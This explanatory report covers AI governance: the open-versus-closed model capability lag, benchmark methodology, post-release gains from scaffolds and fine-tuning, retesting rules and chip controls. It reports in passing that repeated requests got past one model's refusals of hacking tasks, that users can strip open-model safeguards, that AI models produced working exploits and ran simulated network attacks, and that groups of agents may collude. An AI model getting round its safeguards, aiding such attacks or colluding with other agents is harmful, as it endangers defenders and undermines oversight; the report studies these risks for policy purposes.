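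AISI found that open models released from January to September 2025 trailed the frontier in hacking by six to ten months, and that the lag had since narrowed. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, which also measures hacking skills, put the lag at about 5.7 months.

Kimi K3 may have narrowed the general gap again. It scored 157.3 on the ECI in July 2026, about five points below Claude Fable 5, the leading model at the time. But Epoch AI's published scores end in mid-August, before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

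### How researchers compute a lag

The simplest way to measure the lag is to choose a benchmark and a set of scores, such as every multiple of 5%, and count the time between the first closed model reaching each score and the first open model reaching it. DeepSeek-R1, released on 20 January 2025, reached several scores that o1-preview had first reached on 12 September 2024, a lag of 4.3 months.

The measured lag is the age of the closed model that the best open model can match today. Defenders want to know how long open models will take to match today's best closed model, which nobody can measure until it happens. The two figures can differ a lot if closed models have just improved suddenly. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had measured, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It cautioned that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag does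 not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

To combine many benchmarks, CAISI borrows a technique from school testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates a capability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task from the pattern of successes:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI measures capability with a score on which each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving. CAISI then finds the lag by comparing DeepSeek's score with the upward trend in American models' scores.

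### Why 8 points can be four months

The frontier on the ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, an 8-point gap should take 6.9 months to close (8 ÷ 14 × 12). Yet Epoch AI reports a lag of four months, mainly because of how it decides that one model has caught up with another.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch drew many random samples from the benchmark results and recalculated every score for each sample. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of the samples, even if it lost in the other 95%.

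If Epoch AI had required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the average lag would have been six months. The remaining difference of about a month is within the uncertainty of the gap. The gap's 90% interval is 7 to 11 points, or 6 to 9.4 months at 14 points a year.

The choice of rule could halve the measured lag of Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5 at 150.0 but below Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5. Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November 2025, so under the strict rule K2.6 had caught up with the frontier as it stood on 17 November 2025, five months earlier. GPT-5.2 Pro then took the record with 154.2 and held it until 5 February 2026. If K2.6 beat both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro in at least 5% of the samples, its lag falls to two and a half months.

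The 5% rule produces close to the shortest lag the data allow. That suits a defender who wants to be ready early, but it makes open models look more competitive than they probably are. Under this rule, less testing also tends to shorten the estimated lag, because a model with few benchmark results has a very uncertain score and will beat stronger models in more of the samples.

### Biases in the estimates

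Epoch AI thinks its figure may be too low for two further reasons. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks. Closed labs also do not always release their most capable models, so the index leaves out part of the real frontier.

The first effect seems to be large. Across 17 benchmarks in the first half of 2026, open models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. The lag on both kinds of test was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and has grown since. But private tests can overstate the lag, because evaluators often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse than it should.

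DeepSeek V4 Pro compared much better with American models on tests its developer chose than on those CAISI chose. In DeepSeek's own results, it matched American models that were about two months old, while CAISI, which had fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, found a lag of eight months. V4 Pro scored 96 or 97% on three mathematics competitions, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, it scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On a restricted set of abstract puzzles, V4 Pro scored 46% and Opus 4.6 scored 63%.

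Tuning to tests is only one possible explanation for this pattern. The mathematics competitions are so easy for current models that their scores barely differ, while the private tests are harder. An open model could score about the same as frontier models on the easy tests and lower on the hard ones even if its developer had never tuned it to either.

First impressions of a model can be more misleading than either kind of benchmark. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 could match the agentic abilities of Claude Opus 4.8, a model less than three weeks older. CAISI's overall comparison put the lag at six months. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, when Z.ai announced it in August. That score beat both Claude Fable 5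 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI's broader hacking index later placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

Leaving out unreleased models understates how long a company knows about a dangerous ability before the public can download a model that has it. But software companies, hospitals and governments can use that extra time only if the company warns them or lets them use the unreleased model.

### Rules that depend on the gap

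A US export control briefly depended on the gap between open and closed models. The Commerce Department's AI Diffusion rule, issued in January 2025, mainly limited exports of AI chips, but it also required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted published weights, as well as closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one, since there is little point in restricting a model when anyone can download one that is just as good.

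Such a rule adjusts itself as open models improve, unlike the MTOPS limits of the 1990s. How long each control lasts then depends on the lag. If open models are six months behind, the government can restrict a new closed model's weights for about six months before the exemption applies.

How long the restriction lasts also depends on whether officials compare models by capability or by training compute. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025 and scored 147.4 on the ECI. Six and a half months later, Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K2.5, which scored 148.2 after about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Grok 4 would then have been exempt under a capability comparison but still restricted under a compute comparison, because its training used about 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5's.

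Nobody found out how well the exemption would work, because in May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The department objected that the rule burdened American companies and damaged relations with countries that faced tighter limits on chips.

Rules that delay only closed models also become less useful as the lag shrinks. In June 2026 the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when GLM-5.2 came out. The White House later adopted a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking risks of certain closed models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the framework does not appear to cover open ones. A three-month review would take up half of a six-month lag, although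 reviewers could use the time to warn the people who need to prepare.

Chinese developers may lengthen the lag by withholding or delaying the release of weights. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an interface, although Alibaba has released the weights of many other Qwen models. Z.ai first offered GLM-5.3 to selected security partners in controlled settings. Abdullahi reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that the company was delaying the weights to finish safety work. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* put the expected delay at about two weeks, and by October Epoch AI was listing the model as open-weight.

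CAISI's trend measures how far China trails the United States, while Epoch AI's measures how far open models trail closed ones. The two have been easy to confuse because most of the leading open models are Chinese. If more Chinese companies keep their best models closed, the lag between open and closed models will grow even if China falls no further behind the United States. A policymaker who wants to know what criminals can download needs Epoch AI's figure.

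### Benefits and dangers of a short lag

A short lag gives many more people access to nearly the best AI. AISI points out that organisations can run open models privately without sending data to the developer, adapt them to particular jobs, and rely on them not to change or disappear. Researchers can also do safety work that requires access to the weights. Open models are also often cheaper. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task at advertised prices and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

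Defenders can use these models too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach involving OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos called this argument overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders; a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

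The main danger is that developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them. Users can remove the model's safeguards, and some open models have few to begin with. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but repeating the request a few times got past the refusals.

Safeguards on closed models make the practical gap for an attacker smaller than the gap in capability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* tested closed American models with their safeguards switched off to find out the most they could do. Ordinary customers get versions with the safeguards on. An attacker may therefore get more help from an open model that is six months behind than from a closed one that refuses to answer.

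Kimi K3 was clearly behind in those tests. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, it never took full control of the program, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, and the best closed models averaged 28.5. But K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, which is enough for an attacker who can try that many times. The whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

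The simulated network had no active defenders and did not penalise K3 for setting off alarms, so the result applies mainly to small, poorly protected organisations. Size also limits how many people can use such a model. GLM-5.3, for example, has 753 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the frontier within a year, so people without a data centre or a hosting company have to wait longer.

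Once an open model is good enough for a particular attack, a long lag no longer helps defend against it. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but had not yet delivered them to users. In that case, defenders have from the time a fix is published until it is installed, and they would have no longer if the best closed models were two years ahead.

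## Treating a released model as a fixed product

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones mostly compare the models as their developers released them. Safety testing before release likewise compares a finished model with a level of danger. This testing depends on the premise that training settles what a model can do, so one assessment remains valid for as long as people use the model.

Treating a released model as a fixed product was reasonable for early language models, which took in text and returned text. A company could ask the finished model about pathogens or hacking and add safeguards if the answers were dangerous. The approach fails if people later get the same model to do much more than it did in testing.

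### What changes after release

A released model's capabilities can change a lot while its weights stay the same. Someone can connect the model to a web browser, a debugger or laboratory equipment. A better scaffold can break a large job into steps, store notes, and show the model the results of its failed attempts. Several copies can share a task, with one assigning work and others checking it. Users can also pay for the model to run longer.

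Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. Anyone with enough chips can fine-tune an open-weight model to teach it a skill or remove its refusals. Some developers also let customers fine-tune closed models through an interface.

Testers try to allow for these changes through elicitation, which means trying to draw out a model's full capabilities. They give the model tools, try different prompts and scaffolds, and sometimes fine-tune it. But they have limited time before release, and they have to guess what other people will try afterwards.

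### Compute-equivalent gain

An early warning about the size of these improvements came from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed five kinds of improvement: tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. The results were hard to compare because each came from a different benchmark, so Davidson and colleagues converted them into training compute:

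compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

C is the compute used to train the original model. C′ is the compute needed to train a model that does as well as the improved model without the improvement. If adding a calculator helps a model as much as training it with five times more compute would have, the gain is 5.

One example is their calculation for Toolformer, a version of GPT-J that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. GPT-J has about 6 billion parameters and took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP to train. With the tools, Toolformer beat GPT-3, which took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. Dividing GPT-3's training compute by GPT-J's gives a gain of more than 20.

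Fine-tuning GPT-J into Toolformer used about 262 million tokens. At the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that is 6 × (6 × 10⁹) × (2.6 × 10⁸), or roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-J. Toolformer did not improve significantly on translation, even though one of its tools was a translator.

The table gives some of the other results.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Inference cost, as a multiple of the original |
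|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| LATS, an agent scaffold | Over 10 on programming | None | About 80 |
| A trained verifier choosing among 100 answers | Over 26 on mathematics | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science, over 67 on mathematics | About 10% | 1 |
| InstructGPT, fine-tuned on human examples and preferences | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other language tests | About 0.31% | 1 |

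Most of the improvements had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. The extra training usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues concluded that many people who could never afford to train a frontier model could still make one more capable.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. Their definition also assumes that developers trained the comparison models as efficiently as possible, which was not true of GPT-3. Its training data had 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter, and researchers later recommended about 20. A better-trained model could have matched GPT-3 with less compute, so the figure for Toolformer may be too high. Most of the gains also apply only to particular tasks, whereas more pre-training tends to help with everything.

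Compute-equivalent gain can't be calculated for some tasks. One system in the review connected GPT-4 to the web and to a liquid-handling robot, and it could plan and carry out a chemical synthesis from a single instruction. GPT-4 alone cannot handle chemicals, so it has no score to compare with the system's. A regulator who looked only at compute-equivalent gains would miss this kind of change, which may be the most important kind for safety.

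### Inference, systems and assets

By June 2026 a similar argument about the AI industry's safety practices was coming from nine researchers at Google DeepMind, a leading developer, and two at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) argues that testing and safeguarding individual models becomes less effective as more progress comes from outside the base model. It divides these "non-model gains" into three types, each of which causes a different problem for testing before release.

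Inference gain comes from using more computation per task. For example, a new technique for combining many attempts let an Alibaba model with 4 billion parameters perform about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini. Testers who try only one level of computation can miss capabilities that a user with more computation will find. Inference gain also makes safeguards on the best closed models less protective, because an attacker may be able to reach the same level of capability by running an open-weight model for longer.

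A released model can gain capabilities from tools, scaffolds, prompts and narrow fine-tuning. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to discover a previously unknown security flaw. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's Claude Code for a hacking campaign. Testers may not find the best scaffold before release. Once someone does find it, instructions for building it can spread freely, even if the model's weights stay secret.

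Asset gain comes from things the testers do not have, such as classified weapons data, undisclosed software flaws or a government's private facilities for practising cyberattacks. A company therefore cannot test what its model would do with them. Only a few organisations hold such assets, so this gap in testing matters more for what governments can do than for ordinary misuse.

The evidence for asset gain is weaker than for the other two. Goemans and colleagues cite the 2023 review for the claim that specialised data can be worth a 1,000-fold increase in training compute. The review's summary lists two results of that size: InstructGPT's gain in following instructions, and a gain of more than 2,000-fold on mathematics from combining cleaned data with voting among many answers. Neither used restricted data, and the cleaned data alone gave a gain of more than 67-fold. Nobody outside the organisations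 concerned can measure what classified material would add.

Goemans and colleagues also expect problems from continual learning, in which a model's weights keep changing as it works. Developers mostly avoid it in today's language models because learning a new task tends to make a model worse at old ones. If they solve that problem, a model that passed its safety tests could become unsafe through ordinary use, or because users deliberately feed it bad data.

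### The same model with two scores

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows how much a test result can depend on the software around the model. It is a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people needed.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, which puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the failure to the official scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The scaffold also deleted the oldest part of the game's record once the record passed 175,000 characters.

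OpenAI switched on two settings that it already used in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. One kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and the other summarised older material before the context window filled up. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

The foundation now publishes results for a standard setup, which is the same for every developer, and an adapted one that uses the developer's own memory-management tools. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the figures for GPT-6 Astra. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives both scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, but only the standard score for Claude Fable 5.2. Fable's other score, from ARC Prize's *Results*, is so much higher that it must be from an adapted setup.

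| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Suppose a rule placed extra duties on every model that scored at least 85% on a test like this. It would cover none of these models with the standard setup, and all of them except GPT-5.6 Sol with the adapted setup. A rule for only the highest-scoring model would apply to Fable 5.2 with one setup and GPT-6.2 Astra with the other.

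The setup also changes what a tester would conclude about the effect of reasoning effort. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. On the adapted one, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level, including with reasoning switched off. Its best adapted run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for its best standard run. A tester who increased reasoning effort without changing the scaffold would have underestimated the model's best score by 37 points.

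The two setups suit different purposes. ARC Prize uses the standard one to compare developers on equal terms. A regulator who wants to know what customers can do with a model should prefer the adapted one, since it is closer to the products customers use. But even a carefully adapted setup shows only the best result anyone has found so far.

Outsiders can also find good setups. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source kit for building AI agents, scored 99.95% with Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.2%. The two figures may not be comparable, because official scores come from private games and GPT-5.6 Sol scored somewhat higher on the public ones.

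There are also far more people looking for better setups than one developer could employ. According to Faisal, 8,466 teams submitted 98,208 entries to the foundation's 2026 contests. The winners' solutions are open source, so anyone can build on them.

### When a modified model counts as new

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that modifies someone else's model can become responsible for the result as its provider. In July 2025, the Commission issued guidelines that use compute to distinguish a small adjustment from a new model. The company becomes the provider if its modification takes more than one-third of the compute used to train the original.

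Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. One-third of that is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 36 times the estimated compute Meta used to fine-tune it. If the company modifying a model cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, and the original model poses systemic risk, the limit is one-third of the EU threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The test is clear to companies and exempts thousands of small businesses that fine-tune models for harmless purposes. But it would miss every improvement in the 2023 review. The one that used the most compute took about 10% of the original training compute, and InstructGPT took about 0.31%. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1 took about 20% of the compute it had used for pre-training, so an outside company that had turned V3 into R1 would have stayed below the limit. Scaffolds, tools and longer running times use no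 training compute, so they can never reach the limit.

The 15% limit that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed for the United States would have covered R1 but none of the improvements in the review. A much lower limit would also cover many harmless modifications, because fine-tuning for a dangerous skill can take as little compute as fine-tuning for customer service.

A study published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre proposed counting a modified model as new if it behaved differently enough from the original. This test could catch a modification that took little compute but had a large effect, and exclude one that took a lot of compute but changed little, so it fits the law's purpose better.

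However, it is harder to apply. Somebody has to choose the questions and decide how much difference is enough. Teaching a model to answer in a friendlier tone changes almost every answer, while teaching it one step in making a pathogen may change only a few. A company can also estimate compute in advance, but it cannot know how much the answers will differ until it has modified the model. And testers will still miss systems gain if they compare the two sets of weights without the tools customers will use.

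By contrast, the guidelines treat further training by the original developer, before and after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the duties continue without anyone having to decide whether an update is a new model.

### Retesting triggers

Developers' voluntary safety frameworks have dealt with change by setting triggers for new tests. These triggers have mostly used effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for better algorithms. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment at a fourfold increase or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation.

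A trigger based on compute works well while a developer is training a larger model, but it does nothing for a model already in use, because that model's training compute no longer changes. The triggers based on time account for people getting better at using the same weights.

Those intervals now look long. GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 are only 11 weeks apart in ARC Prize's list of results, so a developer may replace its best model before a six-month retest is due. But customers may keep using the older model, and the weights of an open model stay available indefinitely.

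The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI relies more on events to prompt updates. A developer may have to update its report on a model's risks after changes such as new tools, further post-training or more inference compute. This covers changes the developer makes itself, but it may not know about a scaffold that someone else has built. Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest watching agent benchmarks, code repositories, research papers and social media for new techniques, then repeating the relevant tests.

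A model's absolute limit is hard to establish when each new scaffold can raise it, so testers could instead ask what a particular kind of attacker could get the model to do with a given budget and amount of time. A test for a lone criminal might allow a few thousand dollars of inference and publicly available tools, while a test for a government would allow far more. Even this standard depends on a forecast, because the publicly available tools will be better a year later.

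Retesting helps only if someone can act on the result. The developer of a closed model can add safeguards, limit access or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can warn people but can't recall copies they have already downloaded.

### Rules for systems, companies, agents and clouds

Goemans and colleagues call on researchers to study whether four other forms of oversight could work alongside model testing. Under one of these, system governance, a company that builds a product on someone else's model would test the whole product if it can do significantly more than the model alone. A general-purpose agent or a tool for finding security flaws might qualify, while a language-learning app would not. The company knows the software it built around the model better than the model's developer does, but a regulator would have to find the few products that need testing among a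 very large number.

Entity governance regulates the organisation through requirements such as internal reporting channels, safety teams and, in stricter versions, registration. A company might have to review any new scaffold that unlocks unexpected abilities, even if it had not trained a new model. This approach does little about open-weight models used by people outside any regulated company. It can also favour established firms or become mere paperwork.

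Agent governance covers what people allow agents to do and how agents interact. Possible measures include limits on what agents can access, unique identifiers and standard ways for agents to communicate. Groups of agents may fail to coordinate, come into conflict or collude, and testing a single agent cannot reveal these problems.

Large amounts of inference usually run on rented chips, so under cloud governance, cloud providers could check who their customers are and watch for dangerous content or unusual patterns of computing. Only this approach could reach someone running an open-weight model on rented hardware, although checking the content of such work would raise serious privacy problems. Misuse that needs a lot of inference may also look the same as ordinary heavy use. Goemans and colleagues suggest that providers inspect detailed records only if suspicious content coincides with a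 spike in computing.

Several of these proposals would shift some of model developers' current responsibility to other companies, which is convenient for Google DeepMind. But Google also runs a large cloud business, and the paper still expects developers to assess the risks of standard scaffolds and more inference. The paper acknowledges that some of the legal and technical obstacles may prove insurmountable, so it also recommends measures that reduce harm whatever model an attacker uses, such as having synthetic DNA companies screen their orders.

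### How much still depends on the base model

One could reasonably object that scaffolds can only bring out capabilities a model already has, so better base models still account for most progress. Big Sleep and the other well-known examples used models at or near the frontier. Davidson and colleagues also found that many improvements work only once a model is large enough.

ARC-AGI-3 supports the objection. ARC Prize's results show GPT-5.6 at 7.8% on the standard setup in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra at 99.95% on the adapted setup in September. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. The newer model therefore accounts for about 55 of the 92 points gained. The change of setup accounts for the other 37, the gap that The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* stresses.

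That division depends on which improvement is counted first, because the two reinforce each other. The adapted setup added 25 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games and 37 points to GPT-6 Astra's on the official ones. The comparison is loose because the games differ, but it fits Goemans and colleagues' view that complex scaffolds can add more when the model is better. Simple scaffolds tend to add less over time. Davidson and colleagues, for example, found that step-by-step prompting produced smaller gains in more recent models, and developers have since trained reasoning models to work step by step without being asked.

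Goemans and colleagues accept that the best base models still determine the most that anyone can do. But they argue that safety also depends on how many people can do something dangerous, and that scaffolds and extra inference increase that number even when the best base models don't improve.

Testing a model before release is still worthwhile, because a weak result rules out some dangers and a strong one gives an early warning. The pre-release test is also the last one that can lead a developer to withhold an open-weight model.

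Davidson and colleagues suggested building a safety buffer into such tests. Developers would add protections when a model came within some distance of a dangerous level, which would leave room for later improvements. The right distance is hard to choose. On ARC-AGI-3, the adapted setup added about 17 points to Claude Fable 5.2's score, 30 to GPT-6.2 Astra's and 48 to Gemini 4 Argon's. A buffer wide enough for Gemini would have been almost three times as wide as Fable needed, and nobody could have known either figure from the standard test.

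## Early premises that held up

Four premises from the governance papers of 2023 and 2024 still describe AI fairly well. They concern the chips AI runs on, the companies that build the best models, how dangerous abilities appear and spread, and the effects of cheaper training. Each premise has limits, and the figures published alongside them have often held up less well.

### Chips as a point of control

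Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that governments can control computing hardware more easily than data or algorithms. Large clusters of AI chips are detectable because they need big buildings and a lot of electricity. The chips are excludable, since whoever holds one can stop others from using it, and quantifiable, since an inspector can count them and look up their speed. Very few companies can make them. An algorithm has none of these advantages once someone has published it, as the US government found in the 1970s when it failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

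The claim about suppliers has held up well for manufacturing. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build. Design has become less concentrated. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics processors above 90%, while Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia accounted for just over 60% of all AI computing capacity, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest. The two figures measure different markets, but both markets have only a handful of designers. China remains far behind in scale. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI.

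Outsiders can still detect the largest AI computing projects. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* describes how an outside research group can follow construction through satellite images and building permits. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But public information is incomplete, and the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered only an estimated 10 to 20% of existing capacity. Seeing a building also doesn't show who is using the chips inside it, because companies rent many of them remotely.

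Smaller projects are much harder to find. Kimi K2.5, the open-weight model that overtook Grok 4, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. About 2,200 chips could do that in 90 days at the training speed DeepSeek reported for V3. Based on Sastry and colleagues' power figures for Nvidia's H100, those chips would draw roughly 3 megawatts before cooling, compared with 946 megawatts for the computing equipment at Colossus 2. A developer needs more chips for experiments, but a site of that size would not stand out on a satellite image.

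The evidence on excludability is similar. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling, though trade records alone cannot prove it. At $25,000 per chip, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 130,000 H100s. That is less than 1% of the AI computing power sold worldwide by the end of 2025, but almost 60 times the number of chips in the Kimi K2.5 calculation. Export controls can therefore keep a country from matching the largest American data centres while leaving its developers enough chips to follow a few months behind.

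Chips are still easy to count, but it is hard to choose a unit for comparing them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts all chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100s. On this measure, the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, because that also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. The MTOPS formula of the 1990s left out largely the same factors, and a rule based on peak speed today would miss much of the growth in what chips can do.

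### Inference and limits on single training runs

The view in 2023 was that chips mattered to regulators mainly because training a model required thousands of them at once. Sastry and colleagues noted that a few dozen were enough to run one copy of the trained model. They also recognized that inference could use most of the world's AI computing, citing industry estimates of 80 to 90%.

Inference scaling has made chips more important. The number of chips a company controls now limits how many copies of a model it can run and how long each copy can work on a problem, as well as what it can train. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025. Demand has also outrun supply. According to Epoch AI, new AI computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Stewart reports that demand for tokens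 appears to be growing much faster than supply. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes the result as a Jevons paradox, in which each unit of computing gets cheaper but people use so much more of it that total spending rises.

A government that controls chip sales can influence both the training and the use of AI models. But a limit on a single training run covers a shrinking share of what chips contribute, because a developer who stops at the limit can still use the same chips to generate longer answers, run more copies of the model or produce data for the next one.

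Training and inference have also become harder to tell apart from outside. Reinforcement learning alternates between the two, because the model has to write answers before the developer can adjust its weights. When one model writes training data for another, the chips run only inference, although the purpose is training. If inference and training take place in different data centres, an inspector at either site sees only part of the process.

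Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software could identify AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, in tests on ten model designs with cooperative users. Suppose a cloud provider runs 1,000 large jobs, 20 of which are AI training, and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would find 19 of the 20 but would also wrongly flag 49 of the other jobs. Nobody has systematically tested how well the software works when users try to disguise what they are doing.

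Developers may eventually be able to train models without large sites. Ansari cites start-ups that have pre-trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across several continents, with one system exchanging results only once every 38 minutes. Even if a model of that size were trained on 15 trillion tokens, as Llama 3.1 405B was, it would take only 9 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU threshold. Decentralized training is therefore still far from the frontier, but Ansari thinks it could make frontier training harder to detect within a decade.

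There is limited time to use governance measures that depend on chip manufacturing being concentrated. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to build tamper-resistant meters into their chips, and another four years to get enough of those chips into use. By then, manufacturing may be less concentrated.

### The largest spenders and the best models

Pilz and colleagues expected the developers that spend the most on compute to reach new abilities first. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of how much computing power five leading developers used in December 2025.

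| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The best models do come from this group. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the ECI with 166 points, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. The strongest open-weight model of that summer, Kimi K3, scored 157.3.

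Within the group, spending is a much weaker predictor of model quality. Anthropic spent just over 40% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), yet its models have been about as good. Meta used almost as much computing power as Anthropic but was still trying to catch up in May 2026.

The largest training run does not guarantee the best model. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, but GPT-5 passed it on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) a month after Grok 4's release. Larger runs may exist, since leading companies rarely publish how much computing power they use for training. The premise holds up better for a company's whole computing budget, including its experiments, than for any single run.

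Success also leads to spending, which explains some of the link between the two, because good models bring in money for more chips. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. It then agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. xAI had plenty of chips, but its models sold less well than Anthropic's.

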